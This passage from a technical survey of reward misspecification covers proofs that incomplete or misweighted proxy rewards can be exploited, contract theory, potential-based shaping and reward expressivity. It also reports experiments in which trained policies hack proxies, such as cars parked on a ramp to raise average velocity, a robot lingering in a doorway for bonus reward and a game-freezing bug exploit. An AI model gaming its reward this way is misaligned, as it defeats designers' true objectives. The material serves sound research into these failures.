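The recommender's losses are mild because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 concerns attributes with lower floors. For any level of true reward, however low, optimizing a proxy that omits even one attribute eventually brings the true reward down to that level or below, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough and a condition called compactness holds.

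Compactness requires that, for every u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true reward of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses more of the budget. It fails in Neth's example because trading x for y remains worthwhile forever.

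The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, which increases the proxy reward. The new state must therefore be worth less than u, and a robot that keeps raising its proxy reward will eventually leave the set for good.

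Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example of this theorem, but its constraint doesn't quite fit. A diversity of −5 has a square of 25, so lowering diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the system would stop at zero even if the floor were lower. Neth uses a two-attribute constraint that does fit. Extended to four attributes, it requires 2ᴬ + 2ᴮ + 2ᶜ + 2ᴰ to be at most 64. The table gives the true reward at the proxy's optimum under each constraint, again by direct calculation.

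| Attributes rewarded | Squares, floor 0 | Powers of two, floor −10 | Powers of two, floor −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | −24 | −294 |
| Two | 14.1 | −10 | −190 |
| Three | 17.3 | 3.2 | −86.8 |
| Four | 20 | 16 | 16 |

Each added term helps in every column, which supports the critics of short rewards. But in the last column, a designer who has covered three of the four attributes still gets −86.8, and lowering the floor would make the result worse without limit. So in the worst case, even L − 1 terms give no protection. Designers rarely know that their list of attributes is complete, so they can't rely on making a reward safe by lengthening it.

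Neth objects that compactness doesn't predict whether optimization will do harm. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can't fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The true reward is x + y, and the proxy is x. Optimizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If both attributes start at 3, the true reward falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because the floor limits the loss in y to 2 while x gains 2.25. Compactness holds in both cases.

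In another way the condition is too strong, because it excludes any true reward that has a lower limit. Neth argues that optimizing a proxy can be harmful even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. A more natural question is whether all the omitted attributes are at their minimum values in the best possible states. If they aren't, Theorem 1 already implies that a robot that settles at the proxy's optimum has missed the best outcome. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited loss but easier to believe of real cases.

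### Complete lists with the wrong weights

A reward that omits nothing can still have the wrong weights, as with the cleaning robot. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade off those attributes at the wrong rates.

In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Expensive ingredients mean fewer but better meals. Some proxies that give weight to both are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

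A state is Pareto-optimal if no attribute can rise unless another falls. In general, when the possible states are bounded, some complete proxy will push the true reward down to a given level or below exactly when a Pareto-optimal state has a true reward that low. In the recommender with floors at zero, the state with A at 10 and everything else at 0 is Pareto-optimal and has a true reward of 10. Optimizing a four-term reward with weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1 leads close to that state, with a true reward of 10.3, well below the 14.1 from two equally weighted terms.

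In other cases, a bad weight does far less damage than an omission. Under the powers-of-two constraint with a floor of −100, leaving out D gave a true reward of −86.8, while giving it a weight of 0.01 instead of the correct 1 gave 11.0. The further D falls, the less budget it takes to raise it again, so even a tiny weight eventually stops the decline. A designer who suspects that some attribute could go disastrously wrong should include it even if the weight is a guess, at least when avoiding the worst states takes little of the budget. Cross and colleagues prove that bad complete proxies exist, but they don't show how often training would produce them.

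### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics worry will lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid per item may produce more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

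Their model shows how strong the incentive for a measured task should be when another task goes unmeasured. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of slightly more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If we ignore the cost of exposing workers to risky pay, the best bonus rate is

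B₁ − k × B₂.

Suppose an extra hour of drilling basic skills is worth 10 and an extra hour of creative thinking is worth 15. If each hour of drilling displaces 0.4 hours of creative work, the best bonus for an hour of drilling is 4. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best bonus is −2, so the school should discourage drilling even though drilling is valuable in itself. If drilling instead increases creative work, the best bonus exceeds 10.

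Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract sometimes has no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder can move effort freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality moves all the effort to finishing on time, and a fixed wage is better. The proof assumes that builders will do some work without a bonus and will follow the homeowner's wishes when they don't mind which task they do. A robot that learns from scratch doesn't meet this assumption, because it learns nothing without a reward. The advice to weaken incentives fits better when a system already behaves reasonably before the reward is applied, as a language model may.

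Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, add this kind of goodwill to a model of AI systems. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's true objective, drives the system's behaviour. If an attribute has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the system acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation omits the attribute, this weight is only (1 − λ)w. They prove that the system never puts more effort into omitted attributes than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

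The recommender is a special case of their model in which the quality of each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only A and B, at their true weights, the true reward approaches 14.1 as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.5 it is 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. The two-term reward therefore does much less harm to a system whose objective is already fairly good.

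Omissions also matter less when attributes improve together. Wang and Huang note that effort put into reasoning may make a language model's answers both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy alone could improve coherence too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead assume that every attribute uses up the budget, so a short reward with well-chosen terms may do better in practice than their theorems suggest.

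Wang and Huang also argue that rewards leave out more as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or a code editor. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can many pairs of tools. If half of all pairs matter, ten tools bring at least 32 aspects of quality and a hundred bring at least 2,575. Unless designers' spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of these aspects that the reward covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang assume this growth rate rather than measure it, but it is plausible. Their claim that a reward model with a single overall score covers only one aspect, however large the model is, is less convincing, because the true reward is also a single number and covers every aspect.

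### Revising the reward or limiting the robot's impact

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot optimizes one fixed proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing this assumption can make incomplete rewards useful. One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute. With a suitable proxy, every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward. But if the recommender starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, freezing C and D prevents any progress as well as any harm, because they hold nearly the whole budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to freeze attributes nobody has listed.

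Another remedy is to revise the reward as the world changes. Here, an attribute's sensitivity is the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommender, the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises the true reward for a while, after which people must change the proxy or switch the robot off. This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't reduce omitted attributes for no benefit. A wasteful robot might destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

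The two remedies work best together. People reward only the most and the least sensitive attributes, freeze the others, and regularly choose again which to reward. Under some further assumptions about the shape of the true reward and the constraint, this leads to the best possible state. In the recommender, the designers could first reward A and C until both reach 5, which raises the true reward from 16 to 18. Rewarding B and D in the same way then brings it to 20. Two short rewards, used one after the other, do as well as the complete four-term reward. The designers don't have to write down everything they value, but they must recognize which attributes are most lacking at each stage, and with hundreds of attributes they might miss some.

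### How much information a safe reward must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward must specify to be safe in the hands of a very capable system. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and they measure information about the true reward in bits. Let V be the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. Let q be a low baseline, close to what a system would achieve by optimizing a reward chosen without any knowledge of people's preferences. Finally, let p be the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over the environments it might face. A safe proxy must then contain at least

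(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward.

For example, if V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. That is far more than a short formula contains, but little compared with a modern reward model. The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the best outcome turns out to be impossible, the reward must still identify a good alternative, and so on down a long list. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. For an AI that maintains a company's software, their rough guess is that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

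The theorem comes close to proving that simple rewards are unsafe, but its assumptions already contain much of that conclusion. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that the owner dislikes broken plates reveals nothing about broken cups. No short rule could describe such preferences. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a true reward, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences are much more regular than this. The bound also concerns information rather than length, so a designer can't satisfy it by adding arbitrary terms.

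Even under these assumptions, a reward with very little information can be useful if optimization is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that is penalized for straying from a default set of policies, chosen without knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. They prove that if some of these defaults turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, a proxy with at most that much information can lead the system to beat the defaults at some level of optimization pressure. The theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is or how to find the right pressure. In the recommender example, optimization of the two-term reward should have stopped when all four attributes stood at 5, but the proxy reward was still rising at that point, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

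## Models of what added terms do, and whether the optimum can be foreseen

In the recommender and restaurant examples, people valued every attribute for its own sake, so adding a term for an omitted attribute usually helped. Shaping terms instead reward things that matter only as steps towards a goal. Adding one can change which policy is best under the reward, and in some environments the new best policy is the worst one possible for that goal. This result and a theorem about employment contracts together make the strongest formal case for simple rewards. The theorem favours a simple contract when the employer doesn't know everything the worker could do.

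### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an environment with only three states. The states are abstract, but a robot that takes out the rubbish can illustrate them. Most of the time the robot waits for the kitchen bin to fill, which earns nothing. The bin fills with probability ε each minute, and the robot can then carry the bag to the front door. Standing in the open doorway has a true reward of −1 per minute, because it lets the cold in. From there the robot can put the bag in the outdoor bin, which earns M, and go back to waiting.

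Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A robot that always takes the bag out spends, on average, 100 minutes waiting, one minute in the doorway and one minute outside. It earns 99 in 102 minutes, or 0.97 a minute, and no policy does better. Now suppose the designer, to encourage progress, gives the robot 5 for each minute in the doorway with a full bag, a twentieth of the final reward. Under this proxy, taking the bag out earns 105 in 102 minutes, or 1.03 a minute. Standing in the doorway forever earns 5 a minute and is the best policy under the proxy, but its true reward is −1 a minute, the lowest any policy can get.

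Much smaller bonuses also keep the robot in the doorway. By the paper's formulas, any doorway reward above 0.99 is enough, and 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the final reward. A reward with fewer terms works better. If the designer gives 100 for the bag in the outdoor bin and nothing for anything else, the proxy leaves out the cold entirely, but the best policy is still to take the bag out. That omission does no harm because the robot has to pass through the doorway anyway and gains nothing by staying there.

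Whether the bonus does harm also depends on how quickly the household's bin fills. If it fills every ten minutes on average, taking the bag out earns 105 in 12 minutes under the proxy with the bonus, or 8.75 a minute. Standing in the doorway earns only 5 a minute, so the same reward function now leads to the right behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of a state's value. This is how much the robot can expect to earn from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average, if it acts as well as possible. The doorway has a high value, since 100 is one step away, but a low reward. Up to a change of scale and a constant, their proxy is

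(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

They prove that for any β above zero, the best policy under the proxy stays in the doorway if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a β of 0.1, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 0.033. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example with M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the policy in the doorway.

A reward can have this fault even if nobody adds a bonus by hand. When people choose between short clips of behaviour to train a reward model, they may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. The standard method assumes that they judge only the reward collected during the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step and people judge by where it leads, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. The doorway would then get a reward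 of about 97 and the outdoor bin 99, compared with 0 for waiting, and the robot would never leave the doorway. A larger reward model would not help, because the model already fits the choices perfectly and the error is in the assumption about what those choices mean.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which a system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then lengthen the time. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the policy that earns the most reward may be to repeat the first exercise forever.

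An environment is prone to this failure when the system can't visit the most rewarding states often and can stay as long as it likes in some state that is promising but unrewarding. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be common in larger environments that meet both conditions, but they don't prove it.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

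The classic case of a misplaced bonus comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the system for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

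Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward between positions, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the rider can gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely. The loophole disappears if the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back. In the table, which follows from Klassen's numbers, a detour is one step forward and one step back before the rider sets off for the goal.

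| Route | Original reward | With 3 for each step forward | With 3 for each step forward and −3 for each step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The last column always exceeds the original reward by 9, so both rank the routes in the same order. In this example, adding another term corrected the bad one, so the safe version of the reward is longer than the exploitable version.

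Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 by which training multiplies rewards for each step of delay. If the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

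[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave a term that depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same. The bicycle example has no discounting, and its potentials rise from 0 to 9 along the row.

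The method also fixes the rubbish example. If the designer makes 5 the doorway's potential instead of its reward, and there is no discounting, the robot gains 5 on arriving with the bag, loses 5 on leaving, and gets nothing extra for standing there. Klassen notes that an ideal potential would be the state's value, because the best achievable return is then zero from every state, which makes learning easy. The same information ruined the reward when Marklund and colleagues blended it in directly, but it is harmless when the system earns only the change in value from one state to the next.

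Adding a potential doesn't change the order of policies, even if the potential is badly wrong or is a neural network with billions of parameters. Adding such a network makes the reward far more complex in almost every sense, but doesn't make its optimum any more exploitable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues remove potentials, among other additions, before they measure the distance between two rewards, so potentials don't affect that distance either.

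Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. For instance, the plain bonus of 5 in the rubbish example was safe only where the bin filled quickly. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse depends on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, an assumption that later researchers weakened.

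Adding potentials does not fix flaws in the original reward. If that reward omits the kitchen, the same policies still rank highest, and the robot still neglects the kitchen. The guarantee also concerns only how policies rank, and real training may stop long before it finds the best one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, find that how much the method helps depends on the system's initial estimates of how good each action is and on the size of the original rewards. According to the *Reward Shaping* notes, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that designers can get the same benefit by adding the potentials to those initial estimates and leaving the reward alone, so on this account potentials give the system a head start without changing its goal.

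### Contracts that pay a fixed share

Economists have a different argument for simplicity. They consider an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) according to what the worker produces. In theory, the best contract may set a separate payment for every level of output, but many real contracts pay a fixed share. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, explains this by supposing that the employer knows only some of the things the worker could do, and judges each contract by its worst case over everything else the worker might be able to do.

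In Carroll's example, the worker gets a third of the output, and the employer knows of one way of working that would leave the worker with 400 on average. The worker may know other methods, but will choose one only if it is worth at least 400 to them. The employer's share is twice the worker's, so the employer can count on at least 800 on average, however strange the chosen method is.

A contract with a quota can leave the employer with less than a one-third share guarantees. Suppose the known method produces 1,500 and costs the worker 100 in effort. The worker is left with 400 under a one-third share, and also under a contract that pays 500 for any output of 1,000 or more and nothing otherwise. But the worker may know an effortless method that produces exactly 1,000 slightly more than 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. Under the quota, this method pays the worker slightly over 400 on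 average, so the worker prefers it. The employer keeps 500 each time the method succeeds, or about 400 on average, which is half of the 800 that the one-third share guarantees.

Carroll proves that for any contract, there is a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of output, with a worst case at least as good for the employer. He plots the original contract as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. If a method of working has uncertain results, its average output and average pay form a point in the region spanned by the curve. The employer's worst case is normally the point in this region with the lowest output at the least average pay the worker would accept. Carroll then draws a straight line through this point that is never below the curve. Paying according to this line gives the worker at least as much as before for any output, and the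 employer's worst case is no worse.

For the quota contract, the line runs from zero output and zero pay to an output of 1,000 and pay of 500, so it pays the worker half of output. The known method would leave the worker with 650 under this contract, so the employer is also guaranteed 650, up from 400. By Carroll's formula, the best share for the employer to offer is about 26%, which raises the guarantee to 825.

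Like the employer in Carroll's model, the designer of a reward function can't list everything a capable system might do. Carroll's result supports the intuition that finely tuned rewards invite gaming, and it locates the weakness in features such as a pass mark, which rewards barely passing as much as doing well and makes it attractive to gamble on passing. A fixed share is best because the employer doesn't know all of the worker's options, and Carroll notes that an employer who did know them would generally do better with a nonlinear contract.

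But the theorem assumes that the employer can observe output and that output is what the employer values. In reinforcement learning, this would mean that the designer can measure the true reward, which designers usually can't do. A designer who could measure it would not need to limit the agent to a share, because a reward is only a number and the designer gives nothing up by using all of it. If output means meals served and the restaurant also cares about satisfied customers, the contract guarantees only meals. The recommender's true reward had four terms, so a fixed share of it would also have four, and Carroll's argument for linear contracts therefore does not support the two-term proxy.

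The model also assumes that pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, that both sides care only about averages, not risk, and that the worker can't gain much privately from methods that are bad for the employer. Carroll says the model is unsuitable if, for example, the worker might steal all the output. A system that can tamper with the device that measures its output poses a similar problem, since it can earn a share of output that doesn't exist.

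Even within the model, the best contract sometimes has extra terms. Suppose the employer knows a minimum cost for each result and can observe other variables that bear on this cost. Carroll proves that some best contract is then a weighted sum of output and those variables, plus a constant. For instance, if work with erratic results may be cheaper than work with steady results, the best contract can include a term for the square of output, without adding any pass marks.

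Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, let the employer choose the contract at random and show it to the worker before work starts. Randomizing can guarantee the employer more than any single contract, sometimes by an arbitrarily large margin. At least one optimal scheme uses only linear contracts, with the worker's share drawn from a continuous range. They acknowledge that the scheme can be called simple, because the worker only ever sees a fixed share, or complex, because the employer chooses among infinitely many.

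### Tasks that a simple reward cannot express

Making a reward simpler may also make it impossible to specify the right behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The paper considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference among policies, and an order of preference among sequences of states and actions. Each way can specify some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

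One of their examples is equivalent to the following. A robot visits the front door and then the back door, and can lock each or leave it unlocked. The owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't mind which. The reward at the back door can't depend on what the robot did at the front. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. If the front door is locked, leaving the back door unlocked must earn at least as much as locking it. If the front door is unlocked, locking the back door must earn at least as much as leaving it unlocked. Since the reward for the back door is the same in both cases, the two actions must earn equal amounts. The same reasoning applies to the front door. All four combinations therefore earn the same total reward, so locking both doors or neither is also optimal.

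The designer could solve this by letting the reward depend on what the robot did earlier. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on a full history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. The designer could also use several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't involve chance, there is a reward of this kind that captures it. For example, one number could count locked doors and the other unlocked doors, and a policy would be acceptable if both were at least 1. Both solutions make the reward more complex, but no choice of weights works without one of them.

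Some of these failures are less serious. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that one of Abel and colleagues' examples requires a reward that ranks one policy above another when the two differ only in a state the system never reaches. It also helps to require only that acceptable policies score higher than unacceptable ones, without having to score the same as each other. Suppose the owner minds only if both doors are unlocked. No Markov reward makes the other three policies exactly equal and better than this one, but a reward of 1 per locked door gives 2 for locking both, 1 for locking either one alone, and 0 for leaving both unlocked.

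To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. The door example therefore isn't an isolated case, though Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold outside these toy environments.

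The paper also shows that if the reward can be any number, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. If the designer allows only a finite list of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. A reward with few distinct values may therefore be hard to design correctly, even if it is easy to read.

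### Whether a readable reward is predictable

Supporters of short rewards argue that people can foresee what a readable reward will lead to. This is easy to check for the cleaning robot. Suppose it has six minutes, and the attic and the bedroom take three minutes each while the kitchen takes five. The reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The robot cleans only the kitchen, because that earns 3 and the other two rooms together earn 2.5. If the designer lowers the kitchen's weight by a fifth, to 2.4, the robot cleans the attic and the bedroom instead and leaves the kitchen dirty.

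The time available matters just as much. The table keeps the kitchen's weight at 2.4.

| Minutes available | Rooms cleaned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | Bedroom | 1.5 |
| 5 | Kitchen | 2.4 |
| 6 or 7 | Attic and bedroom | 2.5 |
| 8 to 10 | Bedroom and kitchen | 3.9 |
| 11 or more | All three | 4.9 |

With a sixth minute, the robot abandons the kitchen, and with an eighth, it abandons the attic. Few people would guess this from the three weights, even though the weights are easy to read and the robot measures everything correctly. A house with 40 rooms would have about a trillion combinations to compare. A computer might still find the best one quickly, but the designer would be relying on the calculation rather than on how easy the reward is to read.

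A reward with a single term avoids these trade-offs, so the designer can predict more confidently whether the robot will do the rewarded task, but can't predict what else it will do. If the robot is rewarded only for a clean attic, it will clean the attic whenever it has three minutes, and the exact weight doesn't matter. But if it has six minutes, the reward gives the designer no way to tell whether it will spend the other three on other rooms.

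Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats sparse and informative rewards as conflicting aims and proposes an algorithm meant to reconcile them. A teacher starts from a reward that already specifies the task and works out the best policies under it. The algorithm then designs a new reward that should keep those policies best, speed up learning and be non-zero in only a few states. The test environments include a room of 49 squares and a corridor where the system must pick up a key before going to the goal. In both, Devidze compares a reward limited to five non-zero states with a potential-based one, which can attach a number to every state and action. A later version of the method arranges the reward as a small decision tree that a person can read.

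People can predict the results of such a reward, but mainly because the teacher worked out the best policies before designing it. The argument for short rewards depends on the reverse order, in which a designer writes a short rule and then predicts its consequences. The new reward also keeps any mistakes in the original one, and the teacher's calculation applies to only one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that this last limitation can be unavoidable, because for some tasks a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them. They conclude that the designer may need to know exactly which environment the system will face.

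A readable reward still helps people find its faults without having to foresee the best policy. Someone who sees the robot skip the attic can work out why from the weights and the cleaning times, which is much harder with a neural network. A reader can also spot a missing room, as with the attic-only reward.

A reward function can be easy to understand even when the best way to maximize it is unknown. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, yet nobody knows what perfect play looks like, or even whether White can force a win. Anyone who could predict every move of a perfect player could also play perfectly. The best way to play also depends on the rules. If pawns couldn't advance two squares on their first move, it would change, but the reward would stay the same.

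People can predict that a strong program will usually beat a weak one. That is enough for chess, where little matters except winning, but not for housework, where other things matter too. To foresee that a robot will break down the bedroom door on its way to the attic, the owner would also have to know how strong the door and the robot are, and how long the robot would take to open the door properly.

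## Experiments with hand-written rewards

Experiments can show what training does with a flawed reward, whereas theorems and economic models show what an optimizer could do with one. A clean test of whether the number of terms matters would fix the true reward, the environment and the training method, then compare proxies with different numbers of terms, all measured and weighted equally well. None of the experiments in this section does this. They compare kinds of flaw, ways of writing a reward, or ways of repairing one, and the number of terms either stays the same or changes along with other things.

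### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiment of this kind, which used four simulations. In one, a policy drives some of the cars on a highway. In another, it sets the level of social distancing during a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

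Pan and colleagues specified a true reward for each task and wrote nine flawed proxies in all. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. They varied the optimization pressure mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation.

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policies grew. In four of those cases, it dropped sharply at a certain size, when the policy began to behave differently. A designer who first tests a reward on a policy below that size would get little warning of the drop. Making a policy more capable in other ways could also lower the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the cars' acceleration did this while leaving the proxy reward roughly unchanged.

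The table sorts the proxies by type of flaw, using the paper's own three types.

| Type of flaw | Simulation | The proxy's flaw | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Wrong weights | Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong weights | COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No |
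| Wrong weights | Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Different terms | Traffic | Rewards velocity instead of short commutes | Yes, abruptly |
| Different terms | COVID-19 | Leaves out political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Different terms | Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No |
| Different terms | Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of financial cost | Yes, gradually |
| Restricted scope | Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |

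Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, different terms in three of four, and restricted scope in its only case. This seems to agree with the economic models, in which a badly weighted term often did less damage than a missing one. But these counts come from re-reading nine cases that Pan and colleagues chose as illustrations, without setting out to compare the types.

The "no" entries also cover only the effect of policy size. When Pan and colleagues trained longer on the Riverraid proxy with wrong weights, the true reward first rose and then fell. They also assembled a set of policies for testing detectors of bad behaviour, including some trained on the two traffic proxies with wrong weights. Judging by true reward, one author labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic for one proxy and 9 of 12 for the other. If these results are included, wrong weights did harm in three of four cases,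 the same as different terms.

Only the second COVID-19 proxy simply drops a term. The true reward balances health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy omits political cost. Larger policies tightened restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This does very well on the two remaining terms, but strict rules are unpopular when people see few signs of illness. The case supports the critics of short rewards, though how strongly depends on the weight the experimenters gave to unpopularity.

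The diabetes case shows how much can depend on which reward the experimenters call true. The proxy is the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the cost to a patient who pays $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger policies lowered the risk but raised the total cost. At those prices, they must have used more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each emergency visit they prevented. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulator but treats health as the true reward and cost as the flawed proxy. Most patients presumably care about both, in which case each proxy is incomplete.

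In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting turned out harmless. The more capable policies shot less but survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Some policies instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. This is a fault in the environment more than in the reward.

### The car that never merges

One of the traffic proxies is very easy to read. In this simulation, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. The policy controls the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy replaces average commute time with average velocity, which seems equivalent because people in faster traffic get home sooner.

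Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average velocity rose. The average commute also became much longer, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

Average velocity and average commute time can both rise at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 28 metres per second, so the average velocity rises to 26.6. Those 19 trips take 36 seconds each, but if the stranded car takes ten minutes, the average trip takes 64 seconds. One stopped car can lower the average velocity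 by at most a twentieth, but it can add any amount of time to the average commute.

This result counts against the claim that people can foresee what a readable reward will lead to. Few people would predict a car parked on the ramp from "average velocity", and tests with small policies would have reassured them. But the result isn't evidence for longer rewards either, because the proxy swaps one measure for another, and a designer could fix it by going back to commute time without adding any terms. Once someone has seen the behaviour, the formula also makes it easy to explain.

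Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies that led to hacking were simply poor approximations of the true reward. For each policy size, they measured the correlation between the two rewards early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. Only the merging proxy had a negative correlation. The other proxies had positive correlations, often strong ones, and several still led to hacking.

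### Repairing a reward by adding to it

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes a hand-written reward far more complex. It keeps the original proxy and adds a neural network, g, that learns to correct it:

repaired reward = proxy + g.

In each cycle, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs examples of that policy's behaviour with examples from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Someone judges which example in each pair is better, and the method trains g on these judgments.

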